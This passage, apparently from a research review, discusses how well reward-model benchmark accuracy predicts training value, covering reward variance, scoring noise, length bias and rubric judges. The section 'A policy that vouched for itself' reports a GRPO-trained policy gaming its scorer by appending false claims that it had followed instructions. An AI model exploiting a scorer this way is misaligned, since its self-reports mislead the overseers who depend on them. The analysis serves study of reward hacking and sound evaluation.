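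Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they hadn't tuned to either benchmark. AIR's Skywork model scored 75.3 percent on RewardBench 2, but 37.5 percent on the benchmark's test of precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", where guessing gives 25 percent.

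### Reinforcement learning also needs spread

Much of the evidence against judging scorers by accuracy comes from reinforcement learning, where the policy learns directly from the size of each score. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to train weaker policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 percent gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO.

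The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Some of these had top scores on RewardBench 2 but barely improved the policy. Such a mismatch can't easily explain AIR's result, because neither of AIR's scorers was built from the policy's base model. Malik and colleagues also didn't test whether the mismatch matters for DPO.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a second requirement besides accuracy. They define reward variance as the variance of a scorer's rewards across the responses that the policy is likely to write for a prompt. If $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training, they prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes a time of at least

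$$T \ge c\,V^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ depends on the policy and the training settings. Reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so even a scorer that orders every pair correctly can train a policy very slowly if its scores are close together.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One scorer kept ArmoRM's order but compressed the differences between scores, so it was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models ordered the policy's responses correctly only 59 to 66 percent of the time, but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the compressed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance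 and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more with longer training. Policies trained with the imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall as they learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

The variance result doesn't apply to standard DPO without a gap filter, because the compressed scorer would produce exactly the same pairs as ArmoRM.

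Another finding from the same paper is more relevant to DPO because it concerns how responses are ranked. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76 percent accurate on such responses but 59 percent accurate on the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's responses was 63 percent accurate on other models' responses and 66 percent accurate on the policy's own. The first would score higher on a benchmark built from other models' responses, but the second would label on-policy pairs more accurately.

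### The top score is partly luck

Benchmark accuracy averages over many pairs, while a rule that pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one uses only the extremes. High scores come partly from quality and partly from scoring errors in the response's favor, so picking the highest-scored response tends to select for those errors too.

Suppose a prompt has eight responses and each score $s$ is the response's quality $q$ plus random noise $\varepsilon$:

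$$s = q + \varepsilon.$$

Quality and noise are independent and follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages $1.42 \times 1.41 \approx 2.0$ above the mean. Because quality and noise have equal variance, each accounts on average for half of this difference. The chosen response's quality therefore averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, compared with 1.42 for a perfect scorer.

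The lowest score is likewise too low, so the pair appears to differ by 4.0 but really differs by 2.0. The label is still usually right. This scorer would order two random responses correctly 75 percent of the time, but its top-ranked response would be better than its bottom-ranked one about 96 percent of the time. Random noise mainly makes the two responses look further apart in quality than they are.

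Real scorers can also make rare but large errors, and with more candidates, it is more likely that one scored far too high will rank first. Frick and colleagues measured how often a reward model's top pick was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On a set of coding problems, many reward models' top picks were correct less often once the number of candidates passed some point.

### Consistent errors become lessons

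The policy can learn a scorer's consistent preference, such as one for long responses, from the preference pairs. Random noise in the scores is unrelated to the text of the responses, so it gives the policy no pattern to learn.

The table compares three hypothetical scorers, each picking the best and worst of eight responses. In this example, length is unrelated to quality, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

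| Score | Accuracy on random pairs | Chosen response's lead in quality | Chosen response's lead in length | Pairs with a longer chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus random noise | 75% | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Quality plus length | 75% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 96% |
| Quality plus 0.7 times length | 81% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 90% |

The scorers in the top two rows are equally accurate, but training on the second one's labels would push a model toward longer answers as strongly as toward better ones. The scorer in the last row is the most accurate, yet the answer it prefers is still the longer one in 90 percent of pairs. If users dislike long answers, this scorer could produce a worse model than the noisy one.

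The measured preference for longer answers can be large. In the AlpacaEval tests by Dubois and colleagues, asking one model for detailed instead of concise answers nearly tripled its raw win rate.

The damage this does depends on the task. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that favors the longer response, and it picked the correct answer in 50 percent of their mathematics pairs but only 31 percent of their coding pairs. A scorer with a strong preference for length would therefore mislabel most of those coding pairs. Two well-known reward models also did worse than guessing on the coding pairs (44 percent for InternLM2-7B and 49 percent for Nemotron-4 340B), though the test doesn't show whether length was the cause.

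A scorer may also consistently favor traits other than length that the developer hasn't thought to measure. A rubric change can pass every benchmark check and still shift the behavior of the model trained with it.

### A policy that vouched for itself

The clearest case of a policy exploiting its scorer comes from Liu and Wang. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of four rubric-based scorers, once using DPO and once using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In the GRPO runs, the policy wrote six new responses to each prompt, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards. The table shows each scorer's average accuracy on 11 preference tests and the benchmark averages of the policies trained with it. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 on the benchmarks.

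| Scorer | Preference accuracy | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, first version | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, second version | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but GRPO training with Rubric-ARM made the policy worse. Its strict accuracy on IFEval fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent. After training, 133 of its 541 IFEval responses ended in a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before. Of those 133, 56 included an explicit claim that the instructions had been followed, compared with one before training.

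These additions often broke the rules that the policy claimed to have followed. On another benchmark, the policy violated 63 percent of the constraints on capitalization, up from 4 percent. IFEval's loose scoring also checks a response without its first or last line and without some formatting. Under that scoring, accuracy was 75.4 percent, slightly above the untrained policy's 74.5. So the answers themselves were often fine, and most of the harm came from the text the policy added around them.

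Rubric-ARM's judge only reads a response, so a confident statement of compliance may influence its verdict. ReVeR's judge also gets counts from a program, which such a statement can't change. At most 2 of the 541 responses from each ReVeR-trained policy explicitly claimed compliance.

General preference benchmarks can fail to detect this kind of failure, or even give higher scores because of it. The Rubric-ARM policy's score on Arena-Hard rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 points after a correction for style.

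DPO with the same scorer still improved the policy, probably because all the DPO candidates came from the untrained policy, which rarely wrote text vouching for its own responses. If such text was as rare on the training prompts as on IFEval, only about 1.5 percent of prompts would have had an explicit claim of this kind among their eight candidates. The scorer may have favored those responses, but there were too few to affect the training data much.

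With GRPO, the policy keeps writing new responses as it changes. Once a claim of compliance earns a higher reward, the policy writes more such claims, which the scorer rewards again. Fixed pairs break this loop because the responses the policy learns to write during training are never scored. Iterative DPO partly restores the loop by scoring new responses in every round.

The training settings may have contributed as well. Liu and Wang set the penalty for moving away from the reference model to 0.0001 for GRPO and 0.1 for DPO. These values aren't directly comparable because the methods use rewards on different scales, but the GRPO penalty did very little to keep the policy close to the reference model.

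### Machine-written sections that outscored the experts

A scorer can also consistently prefer writing that resembles a language model's. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with published computer science papers in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from each paper and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges.

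When the judges compared the two versions in both orders, they preferred the machine-written one 63.5 to 84.6 percent of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. With a standard rubric that GPT-5.6 wrote for each missing section, the machine-written version scored higher every time. The length limit rules out a simple preference for longer text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), which covers Meta's September blog post announcing the result, reports that replacements were two to three times as long as the originals in early tests without a limit.

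The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper and penalized experts for leaving things out on purpose. Li and colleagues then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that expert sections would score higher. On five papers held out from this process, the experts' average lead went from −4.2 to +2.8 points. The revised rubrics put more weight on selecting the right details and keeping to the section's purpose.

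There is little evidence from human readers. In a blind comparison, the researchers read sections that Qwen3.5-27B wrote for their own papers before and after reinforcement learning with the revised rubrics. They preferred the trained model's version 16 times and the original model's twice. This supports the revised rubrics, but it doesn't show how a model trained with the standard rubric would have done. The researchers also didn't report a blind comparison of expert and machine-written sections, so the conclusion that the judges were wrong depends on the assumption that a published expert's section is better.

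Preference pairs usually contain two machine-written responses, so a scorer's general bias toward machine writing wouldn't affect the label. A bias toward breadth would, because it favors whichever response covers more material. A preference benchmark made up of model responses might not reveal this bias, particularly if its own labels also reward breadth.

### When accuracy does predict training value

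Accuracy is a good guide when a developer uses the scorer only to choose among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several responses and the scorer picks the one to show the user. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, using Tulu-3-8B-SFT to write 16 responses to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average result on seven benchmarks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same pattern for a 13-billion-parameter model on coding and mathematics. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer is optimal for best-of-N, whatever the spread of its scores.

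Choosing the preferred response for DPO is the same operation, so accuracy should matter there too. Liu and Wang's results support this, since the two more accurate of the four scorers they tested trained the two better DPO policies. The less accurate of the two ReVeR versions trained the better policy, but the versions differed by only 1 point in accuracy.

The experiment by Frick and colleagues gives the broadest support for accuracy in DPO. Of the measures they tested, accuracy on a large set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena best predicted how users rated the trained models, with a reported correlation of 0.77. But with nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to exaggerate the correlation. The test pairs and the users' ratings also came from the same website, so accuracy on those pairs may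 predict other users' ratings less well.

Accuracy on correct answers was a weaker guide, with a correlation of about 0.6, calculated from the rounded figures in the table above. InternLM2-7B, for example, did worse than guessing on the coding pairs, but the model trained with it was rated third highest.

A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories also predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy separately on categories such as mathematics, coding and hard prompts. The correlation with the ratings peaked at 0.80 when they used an accuracy near the bottom of each reward model's range. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, even if the reward model is accurate everywhere else.
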